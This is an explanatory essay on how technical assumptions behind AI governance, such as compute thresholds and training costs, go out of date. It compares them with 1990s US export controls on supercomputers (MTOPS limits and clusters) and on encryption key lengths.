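# How the technical assumptions behind AI governance go out of date

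## Technical premises in AI governance, 2020 to 2023

AI governance is the field concerned with how governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It includes statutes, export controls, companies' own safety policies, and a research literature that proposes and criticises all of these. Much of that literature is about institutions and incentives, but a good deal of it also relies on technical claims about how developers build AI systems, how much that costs, and which organisations can do it. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers included many such claims in their proposals, and legislators wrote some of them into law. Several no longer hold, but others do, including a few that critics gave up on too early.

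In a policy argument, a technical premise is a claim about how a technology works, what it costs or who can build it. If the premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, however careful the legal reasoning.

An unusually clear example is Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes a way for governments to check that nobody, including a rival state, is training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model). Firmware on specialised AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model in the chip's memory, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match the saved copies against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret.

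The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the size of the forbidden run. Suppose the run used a share q of the developer's chips, and each of those chips still holds a saved copy. A sample of s chips misses the run with probability (1 − q)^s. For a 90 per cent chance of catching it, inspectors need to sample about 230 chips if q is 1 per cent and about 2,300 if q is 0.1 per cent. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and a small enough run could go undetected on those.

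The scheme works only if dangerous models require large training runs. Shavit stated this as an assumption and reported "intense disagreement" in the field about how long it would remain true. If developers could get the same abilities from small runs, or by some route other than training, a clean inspection would not rule out a dangerous model, even if every part of the system worked as designed.

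### How developers make and use a large model

A large model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed design for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a computer repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This produces broad abilities that are awkward to use. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

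Running the trained model on a request is called inference. Many products also put the model inside a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools.

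All of these stages use compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 53,000 of them busy for that week. A single inference uses far less compute than training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for one inference. At that rate, a trillion inferences, which a popular model can reach, use as much compute as the training run.

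Training compute came to look like the measure of capability because researchers found that model performance improves predictably with it. Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, depends strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used in training, and only weakly on details of the model's shape. The relationship is a power law. For compute C it has the form L = a × C^(−b), where researchers fit the constants a and b to data, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss L by the same factor. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting such a curve to small models.

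On average, models with lower loss do better on practical tasks, but improvement on a particular task can be abrupt. In the GPT-3 family, scores on addition, subtraction and multiplication stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training and then climbed. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come largely from all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answered that for many purposes all-or-nothing performance is what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. Risk depends not only on capability but also on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler traced the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, and concluded that compute is "only a very crude proxy" for risk. They still supported using it as a first filter, because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts and an outsider can check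 it without seeing the company's secrets.

### Five premises of the period

The most important premise was that pre-training compute tracks capability. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that one simple approach would be to treat any broadly trained model above a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as possibly dangerous, because compute correlates with the breadth and depth of such models' capabilities. Shavit put total training compute first among the properties that inspectors could verify.

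Writing just after this period, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that research on scaling laws related performance only to pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The 1 per cent figure is a fragile technical premise because it reflects how developers divided their compute at the time. They also cite estimates that inexpensive improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

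Another premise was that advanced models were expensive to train. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler later estimated that chip rental would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and excluding staff and experiments. Policy writers inferred from such figures that only a few organisations could attempt a frontier run (one that produces a model among the most capable of its date), and that a regulator could name, license and inspect them. In their section on uncertainties, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their regime partly relied on this. If millions of actors could afford to build such models, they wrote, regulation might have to shift towards how people use them and how to defend against dangerous uses.

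Another premise is that open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by long enough for governments and companies to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everybody. This premise is harder to trace to a specific sentence. The closest Anderljung and colleagues come to a figure is their remark that others commonly reproduce or improve on newly announced results within one to two years. That figure covers reproduction by anyone, including closed competitors, and they meant it as a warning about how fast capabilities spread. Their examples vary widely. OpenFold took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, while DeepMind had a language model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Stanford researchers needed about three months, and less than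 $600, for an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Readers who took the one-to-two-year figure without these examples got a more reassuring picture than the paper gives.

Another premise was that a model's abilities are settled at release. Policy texts more often built this into a procedure than stated it. Under such a procedure, a developer tests the model, decides whether to deploy it, and keeps relying on the test results afterward. Heim and Koessler came close to this premise when they wrote that minor variants of an already evaluated model may not need a new evaluation, although they wanted evaluations repeated periodically and for each new model family. Anderljung and colleagues doubted the premise. They listed techniques that had drawn new abilities out of finished models, such as giving the model a calculator or asking it to think step by step, and suggested repeating a lighter version of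 the risk assessment about every three months.

Finally, many proposals treated running a model as less important than training it. Anderljung and colleagues called inference "vastly cheaper" than training and concluded that far more people could misuse a frontier model than could create one, which is a reason to intervene early. Shavit left the spread and use of trained models out of scope, partly on ethical grounds. People can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so policing inference would mean policing personal computers. Both arguments are reasonable, but the premise combines two claims, that a single use costs little and that spending more on each use adds little ability. The case for watching only training depends on both. By 2026, the emphasis on training had become a standard complaint. *Beyond Training* (2026) opens with the charge that compute governance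 is, in practice, "a governance of training".

### Four ways a premise fails

Sometimes the relationship behind a premise still holds, but its figure is out of date. The usual cause is algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^24 three years later, a 20-fold drop; across the interval, the drop could be from 6-fold to more than 250-fold. A regulator can fix this by updating the figure, provided somebody measures the rate. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as newer models improve on standard tests.

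Raising or lowering a threshold does not help when the proxy it is based on stops tracking its target. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is about, as training compute stands in for capability. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how this proxy weakened. Using more compute at inference did little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning changed that, and pre-training lost some of its relative importance. In one case the paper cites, a new way of using inference compute brought a small model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Heim and Koessler had foreseen that pre-training might come to matter less, but expected any such shift to be gradual.

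In other cases the regulated object changes. A rule may define its subject as one model, trained once by one developer, but a product may combine several models and a scaffold, or use a model that a second company has trained further. Anderljung and colleagues raised a version of this problem, in which a developer releases the weights of a model that falls below a compute threshold, somebody else continues the training, and the total compute exceeds the threshold. Even if the threshold is right and compute still tracks capability, it is unclear whose model the rule covers. Heim and Koessler also found no common distinction between a "model" and a "system".

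Some claims were wrong from the start. If "inference is cheap" meant that training consumed most of the compute in AI, it was mistaken well before 2020, because Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI had written in 2018 that inference accounted for the majority. Checking the claim at the time would have caught the error without any scheduled updates. Forecasts are harder to sort, because the line between a claim that was always wrong and a number that was overtaken is often a matter of judgement. In January 2022 Lohn and Musser, working from older figures, expected the growth trend in the compute demand of the largest models to break within two to three years, and well before 2026. Sevilla and Roldán still measured growth of four to five times a year in data running to May 2024. The forecast may have rested on a bad estimate, or investors may have spent more than anyone had reason to expect.

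Law is more exposed to all four than research is, because a researcher can correct a premise in the next paper, while a legislature has to fix a number or a definition and usually has to legislate again to change it. Companies need to know before a training run whether a rule applies to it, which favours a plain figure over a better but vaguer test of danger. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs will reach a threshold set ten times above them in about 20 months. In a 2023 policy paper quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Microsoft called a compute threshold perhaps "the best option on offer today" but thought the measure unlikely to last. Pistillo and colleagues want any threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it.

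A paper can also include doubts that a legal text cannot. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and declined to recommend any definition. That October, the White House put the same figure into an executive order.

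## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

American law had used a fixed amount of computing power as a threshold before. From 1991, the United States and Japan restricted exports of computers above a set speed to countries they considered a risk. US officials had to raise the limit repeatedly over the next decade, and by January 2002 it was almost a thousand times higher than in 1991.

Officials controlled computer exports to stop the Soviet Union, and later a longer list of states, from using Western computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes and track submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, traced how the policy developed. Until the mid-1980s Washington controlled nearly all computers sold to communist countries. This became impractical once manufacturers around the world were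 producing millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of these for export. Controls remained on the most powerful computers, including about ten machines named in a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan. The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that they could not predict the decisions.

In June 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance limit. They rated each computer by its Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and set the limit at 195. An engineer could calculate the rating from the hardware alone, based mainly on how fast each processing element worked and how many bits it handled at once, and to a lesser extent on how quickly data moved inside the machine. The formula did not account for software or the buyer's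 intended use, and it worked for desktops as well as Cray supercomputers. Like training compute, MTOPS was an attractive proxy because it was easy to calculate. Officials were concerned about whether a buyer could solve a particular military problem, which MTOPS did not measure directly.

### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues argued that the policy rested on three premises: some important military problems required high-performance computers, hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and governments could control the machines. They turned these premises into a test for any proposed limit.

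A sensible limit lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the rules, either by building it or by buying a model too common to control. A Cray needed its maker's help to install and run, which kept the maker in touch with the customer, but a multiprocessor workstation might be sold through a dealer, and its owner could add processors later. The upper bound is the lowest performance above the lower bound that any of the feared applications requires. To find it, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest machine on which they could usefully do each job and looked up its MTOPS rating. The requirement for a given problem tends to fall as algorithms improve, while uncontrollable machines keep getting faster, so the range eventually closes unless new and more demanding applications appear.

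The study put the lower bound for a control limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Above that bound, it identified a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have been above the lower bound and still covered both groups. The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above both groups. It recommended repeating the calculation at least once a year.

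The Clinton administration changed the rules in January 1996. The study was a key element in that decision, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and 46 other countries, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The civilian limit matched the top of the Stanford range. The military limit was less than half the lower bound, so by the study's reasoning nobody could enforce it. Exporters also had to tell military buyers from civilian ones, which GAO noted could be difficult in China.

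A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Plenty of military work still used fast computers, but it had become hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that enforceable controls would seriously delay.

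### The limit and ordinary machines

The table compares the limits with the machines that buyers could get at the time. From 1996 the limits are those for tier 3, and the table omits some intermediate steps. The figures up to 1995 come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the later ones come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Machines at the time |
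|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some workstations above the limit by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Systems of 4,000 to 5,000 too common to control by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | Machines above 2,000 widely available by 1997 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers | Power Mac G4, up to about 3,200 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Single processors of 3,000 to 4,000; four-processor machines of about 24,000 expected |
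| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One manufacturer producing a server near this level by May |

The two governments agreed on the first figure in 1991. That same year, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete. Early in 1993, an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics asked the newly elected Bill Clinton to raise the limit because her company's workstations exceeded it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, the source of the 1997 entry, said in 1998 that Goodman and colleagues had correctly predicted the spread of such machines.

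The best-known case is the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that Apple launched in 1999. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* puts the slowest model's performance at 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second). One gigaflop is very roughly 1,000 MTOPS, so at its peak the machine exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in tier 3. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, Steve Jobs announced that the government had classified the machine as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to over 50 countries, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

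Apple's advertising overstated the rule. To sell a computer of that speed to a civilian buyer in tier 3, Apple had to notify the Commerce Department first, and it needed a licence only if a government agency objected within ten days. Sales to military buyers in tier 3 required a licence. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, was under a near-total ban on high-performance computers.

The administration had already decided to raise the 2,000 figure to 6,500 because, as it explained in the Federal Register (1999), computers at that level were widely available commercially. But the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required the President to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before changing the level at which exporters had to give notice. The administration scheduled the higher military limit for the same date. The President sent the report on 26 July 1999, so neither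 change could take effect until late January 2000. Apple launched the G4, a desktop computer, during the wait, and for about four months, by TechJunkie's count, it exceeded the limit still in force.

In August 2000 the President raised both the licensing limit and the notice level to 28,000. The licensing limit changed at once, but the waiting period kept the notice level at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Two of the fastest processors expected in autumn 2000 would together have rated roughly 12,500. By the time the notice level rose, according to TechJunkie's dates, the administration had raised the licensing limit again, to 85,000.

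### Clusters

A faster procedure for raising the limit would have solved most of these problems, but not the problem of clusters. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that splits a calculation among them. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters from readily available components that reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Six months later the administration set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

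Exporters could legally ship every part of a cluster to a buyer in India or China without a licence, because each machine was below the limit. The combined system exceeded the limit only after the buyer had put it together.

Raising the limit to 70,000 would have removed the inconsistency without making MTOPS a reliable measure. GAO explained that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of processors does not give a valid rating for a cluster, because the cluster loses time handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results. How much time it loses depends on the network and the problem. Clusters suit work that divides into independent parts, but some calculations cannot be divided this way, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can provide them. MTOPS had also become less reliable for single computers, because it left out factors such as the time a processor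 spends fetching data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 had already found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

Goodman and colleagues had anticipated this in 1995, writing that controls could collapse if the industry moved from specialised supercomputers to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine. Yet they gave clustering only minimal weight in estimating the lower bound, and asked for more study of it. They correctly forecast that the bound would exceed 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade, but clusters had reached more than four times that figure.

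GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system, and most of them did not address clusters. One was to restrict the equipment that links computers, but suppliers around the world already sold it cheaply. Another was to count processors instead of calculating MTOPS, but the advisory committee could not find an agreed definition of a processor.

### GAO's objections to the increases

Under the 1998 act, the President had to justify each change on three points: whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the reports inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Defense Department officials said they had relied on that study because they lacked the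 resources to do their own. But the Stanford researchers had asked the government which countries could productively use such computers, and for what, and had received few answers, so the government was raising limits without knowing much about the second of the study's three premises.

After a decade in which the limits lagged behind the market, officials raised the limit ahead of it in January 2002, to 190,000. They justified the increase with an industry prediction that servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that, as of May, only Unisys was producing one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. Computers at or below the new limit could handle 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing.

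The Commerce Department responded by quoting GAO's 2000 report, which had called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters. On that reasoning, delaying a country's purchase of a server mattered little if it could build a cluster instead. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to operate, and that the higher limit let countries of concern avoid those problems. GAO's two reports are in some tension, but controls that could not stop a country from getting this computing power could still make it harder to get.

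### Whether the controls bought time

The case that export controls worked is strongest for the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of hostile countries covertly acquiring and using Western supercomputers. The most powerful Soviet machine to reach series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the American Cray-1 of the 1970s had a theoretical peak of 160 million. The controls were not the only cause of this gap, because the Soviet microelectronics industry was weak anyway.

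The evidence for the 1990s is mixed. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, although skilled labour was cheap in India and China. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete systems from American manufacturers, and opposed using foreign clusters as a reason to decontrol all high-performance computers. Officials inside the department disagreed about how much this performance gap mattered. The State Department thought it mattered little, since weapons designers do not need instant answers and could do most of their work slightly more slowly on uncontrolled computers.

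Controls may also have encouraged the capability they were supposed to delay. India installed a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept its scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, built their own. They introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 commercially available processors, in 1992.

The controls probably delayed a shrinking set of uses, though nobody measured by how much. Goodman and colleagues thought it worthwhile to make adversaries spend more money and time, but wrote that this extra burden falls quickly for machines below the lower bound. By 2001 the licensing system was stopping very little. The Commerce Department received 16 applications that year for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China.

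### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, but it was hard to replace because the 1998 act had written the unit into law. In December 2001 the United States cited the law as one reason for opposing a European Union proposal to abolish MTOPS. The proposal came up in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinated controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the Commerce Department adopted it the following April in its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

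The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, uses weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted floating-point operations per second. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, according to the control-list text in Law Insider's *adjusted peak performance definition*, whereas MTOPS also covered other kinds of operation. In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a similar-sounding measure, adjusted gigaflops, because it said the measure had the same problems as MTOPS and Wassenaar partners would not accept it. The new formula still produced a theoretical peak for a computer's hardware and could not account for machines that a buyer joined together after delivery.

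The reporting requirement remained after a new formula replaced MTOPS. According to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Wassenaar governments agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit under the new formula, and the President's report on the change went to Congress in February 2011.

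## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

While the United States was raising its MTOPS limits on computers, cheap computing power was also undermining its limit on exported encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. In the mid-1990s, American companies could export encryption software easily only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Officials raised the limit to 56 bits, with conditions, at the end of 1996, and largely abolished it in January 2000. By then researchers had publicly broken keys of both lengths, and cryptographers had been warning about 56-bit keys since the 1970s.

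### Key length and exhaustive search

The simplest way to read an encrypted message without the key is to try every possible key, which cryptographers call exhaustive or brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. On average, a search finds the right key about halfway through. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. A network of computers that took a week to find a 40-bit key would take more than 1,200 years to find a 56-bit one.

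Attackers can divide the work of trying every key among many machines. No machine needs another's results, so twice as many machines take half the time. Hardware also gets cheaper. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a key loses one bit of protection every 18 months, so after 24 years a 56-bit key protects only as well as a 40-bit key did at the start.

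Key length is a proxy for security that can overstate it, because it sets only the most work an attacker could face. A flaw in the cipher or the software can reduce that work. In autumn 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner of Berkeley found a weakness in how Netscape's web browser generated its keys that let them recover a key within a few hours on a single workstation.

Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. Companies sold the weaker 40-bit version abroad because of export controls.

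### The rules from 1996 to 2000

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), products with 40-bit keys could generally move to the Commerce Department's list, which had looser rules. Officials considered products with longer keys case by case and approved some financial uses of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data.

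On 30 December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could clear a review in seven days. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery. Key recovery would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each company had to file a business plan and renew its permission every six months. Most computer companies rejected the demand, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*.

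The Bureau dropped the requirement for business plans in *Encryption Items* (1998), which took effect on the last day of the two-year period. After a technical review, companies could sell most 56-bit products anywhere except seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. They could also sell products with keys of any length to insurers, health providers and online merchants in a list of approved countries. On 14 January 2000, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of products with keys of any length to individuals, companies and other non-government users. The seven countries remained under embargo, and exporters still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments.

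### Public demonstrations

The 40-bit limit was supposed to make exportable encryption weak enough for governments to break easily, "yet strong enough to resist the attempts of amateurs", according to *SSL challenge -- broken* (Doligez, 1995). Doligez, a French researcher, had just recovered the 40-bit key to a recorded session of Netscape's export browser, which a member of a cryptography mailing list had posted as a challenge. He concluded that the protection failed against amateurs. Another team broke the same key at almost the same time, according to Clayton's survey, *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

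| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Idle machines |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Computers belonging to about 200 people | 32 hours | Volunteered machines |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One graphics computer priced at $83,000 | 7.7 days on average | $584 per key |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | Idle machines |
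| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | Volunteered machines |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days | Volunteered machines |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One machine with about 1,500 custom chips | 56 hours | Under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and a volunteer network | 22 hours | Not reported |

One reader of Doligez's announcement objected that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal a credit card number when there were cheaper ways to get one. Netscape made a similar argument, putting the computing time at $10,000 or more per session. That defence depended on the price, which soon fell. *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, a company press release posted by Golombek (1996), put the cost at $584. The company spread the computer's price evenly over a three-year working life and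 counted 7.7 days of it, so the figure leaves out labour and assumes that the machine is never idle. Blaze and colleagues calculated that programmable chips could find a 40-bit key for eight cents. They allowed that some ciphers take longer to test, which could be equivalent to adding up to eight bits to the key and would raise the cost to about $20.

*Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) announced the 3.5-hour result on the day Goldberg obtained it. The encryption company RSA Data Security had set the challenge, and the hidden message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." The 56-bit allowance had by then been in force for four weeks.

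The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the export controls, built its machine to rebut official statements about DES. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) leaders told a House committee in June 1997 that the government could not break such encryption by brute force. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, asked how long a $3 million Cray would need to decrypt one message. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." In 1998 a Justice Department official said the FBI lacked resources such as the 14,000 computers used in the previous year's search.

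Those answers were based on general-purpose computers, which are an expensive way to search for keys. EFF budgeted $210,000 for a purpose-built machine, including $130,000 for chips and other materials. Fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time. The machine started on 13 July 1998 and found the key on 15 July, after testing about a quarter of the possible keys. It was designed to take 4.5 days on average. At the speed it reached, it could search every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Finding a 64-bit key would take it about three years on average, if each key were as quick to test as a DES key.

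EFF had a political purpose, but it won an open contest run by RSA's research arm and published the machine's full design so that others could check it. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said in EFF's press release that the machine mattered more than the earlier volunteer searches because an attacker could run it in private. A search by thousands of people across the internet could not be hidden, he said, so it was useless for reading somebody's secret messages.

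On 16 September 1998, two months after the contest, the administration announced that it planned to relax the encryption rules. It may have had other reasons for the timing, but it stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit exports only after a small non-profit had shown that it could break 56-bit encryption.

### Warnings before the rules changed

Officials could have seen from published designs that DES was breakable, without waiting for a working machine. In 1977 Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a much more detailed design, and Clayton reports that a $1 million machine built to it would have taken 3.5 hours per key. EFF complained that Wiener's paper had not brought the issue into public debate.

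Diffie and Wiener also co-wrote the report led by Blaze, which had seven authors and appeared in January 1996, eleven months before the 56-bit allowance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the meeting behind it, so the report had backing from companies that wanted looser rules. But the report included its calculations, so readers could check them. The table gives its estimates of the average time to find a key. The first two rows assume programmable chips that anyone could buy, and the others assume custom chips.

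| Attacker's budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

Export policy needed a key length that governments could break and private attackers could not. By these estimates, a hobbyist could break a 40-bit key but not a 56-bit one, and any company willing to spend $300,000 could break both.

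The group recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection only at the time. An attacker with $10 million would need about six years to find a 75-bit key, and one with $300 million about 70 days. The group argued that data should stay secret for 20 years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as Moore's Law predicted, keys would need about 14 more bits to give the same protection at the end of that period. The group therefore recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. Both figures were minimums because they assumed that attackers would find no method faster than trying every key.

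The estimates were somewhat too favourable to attackers. Clayton thought the figures for programmable chips were optimistic, but only by enough to change the required key length by a couple of bits. The error for custom chips seems to have been larger. The report had predicted that a machine costing slightly more than EFF's would take 3 hours, but EFF's took 4.5 days on average. That is a factor of about 30, or five bits. An error of that size would lower the recommended key length from 90 bits to 85, still far above anything the government was proposing to allow.

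The National Research Council published its study on 30 May 1996, after two years of work for Congress. According to EFF, the members of its 16-person committee who examined the government's claims had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss their criticism by saying they hadn't seen the secret evidence. Tech Monitor reported that the committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology changed. It opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow, a form of key recovery in which a third party holds a copy of each key. The committee also took police concerns seriously, and its proposals included research funds and penalties for criminal use of encryption, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

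In December the administration adopted the committee's 56-bit limit but made it conditional on key recovery, with an expiry date instead of a schedule of increases. Even without those conditions, 56 bits was a weak choice, according to calculations that Blaze and colleagues had published four months before the committee reported. The committee's advice to keep revising the limit held up better than the number it chose.

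### Keeping strong encryption from foreigners

A higher limit on key length would have corrected the mistake about how safe 40 bits was. But the policy also assumed that American export rules could keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, and that assumption would have been open to doubt whatever limit the government chose.

DES was a published standard that programmers anywhere could implement. EFF cited a December 1997 count of 281 foreign and 466 American products that included it. Goldberg described 128-bit ciphers as common throughout the world. The 1996 rule controlled the source code of encryption programs in electronic form but exempted the same code in a printed book. Because of this exemption, EFF published its machine's design only on paper, and the encryption programmer Phil Zimmermann supplied software for printing and scanning the code.

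Ordinary export law had a procedure for companies to argue that a control was pointless because foreign competitors sold the same thing. In the 1996 rule, the Bureau excluded encryption from this procedure, so companies had no official way to challenge the premise that controlling it served a purpose. The Bureau quoted the President's determination that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that courts and the public could not examine the evidence without exposing classified information.

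Officials had law enforcement and intelligence reasons for keeping the controls. Freeh (1996), in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, told senators that strong encryption could make a search warrant worthless, and cited a drug case in which an encrypted telephone had frustrated a wiretap. Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, pointed out that the NSA both protects information and gathers foreign intelligence. That July, in testimony posted online as *excerpt from William P. Crowell* (1997), he warned that a bill to loosen the controls would damage the agency's intelligence gathering.

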